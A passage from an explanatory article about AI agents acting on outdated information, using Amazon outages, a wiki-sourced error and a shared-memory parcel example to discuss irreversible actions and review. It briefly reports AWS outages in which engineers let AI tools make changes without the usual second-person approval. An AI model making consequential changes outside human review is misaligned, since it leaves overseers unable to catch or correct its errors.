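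The incident was one of several in about a week. The Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious ones, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. The Fortune headline links the wiki to the site crashing, but neither the article nor Amazon's statement establishes that the advice caused the outage.

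The bad advice came from a company wiki rather than the tool's own memory, and an engineer, not the tool, acted on it. Amazon hasn't published what the wiki page said, how old the information was or what the engineer changed. Accounts also differ on the role of AI. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools.

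A report like this shows that outdated information can pass through an AI system and contribute to a real failure, and it can reveal which safeguards failed. It can't show how common such failures are, because nobody publishes how many actions agents take or how many are based on outdated claims. Large outages make the news, but a parcel sent to an old address probably looks like an ordinary mistake. Companies also have reasons to describe causes in ways that suit them. A useful count would require agents to log which memory entries were in their context at each action, and someone to check a random sample of those actions.

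### Which actions make an outdated claim most costly

An agent that reserves the wrong room can cancel the booking, but it may not be able to recover a payment, restore a deleted file or withdraw an email that disclosed private information. Irreversible actions therefore usually justify checking the claim first. An agent can often postpone the irreversible step, for instance by preparing a payment but not sending it until someone confirms the account.

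Another concern is that an agent may act without anyone reviewing what it does. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* describes two earlier outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let AI tools make changes without the usual approval from a second person. Nobody has reported that outdated information was involved, but the cases show how easily engineers can skip a review.

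Having a person involved isn't enough by itself, since the wiki's information reached Amazon's systems through an engineer. A reviewer has little reason to object to "Book courier?", but if the request is "Book courier to the address saved 14 months ago", they can tell that the address needs checking.

An outdated claim can do more harm when many agents rely on it. Suppose 200 agents each send one parcel, and each agent has its own stored address with a 1% chance of being outdated. On average, two parcels go to the wrong address. If all 200 agents read one shared entry with the same 1% chance, the average is still two, but there is a 99% chance that no parcels go to the wrong address and a 1% chance that all 200 do. Sharing memory makes a large failure much more likely, but it also makes errors easier to prevent, because checking that one entry protects every parcel.
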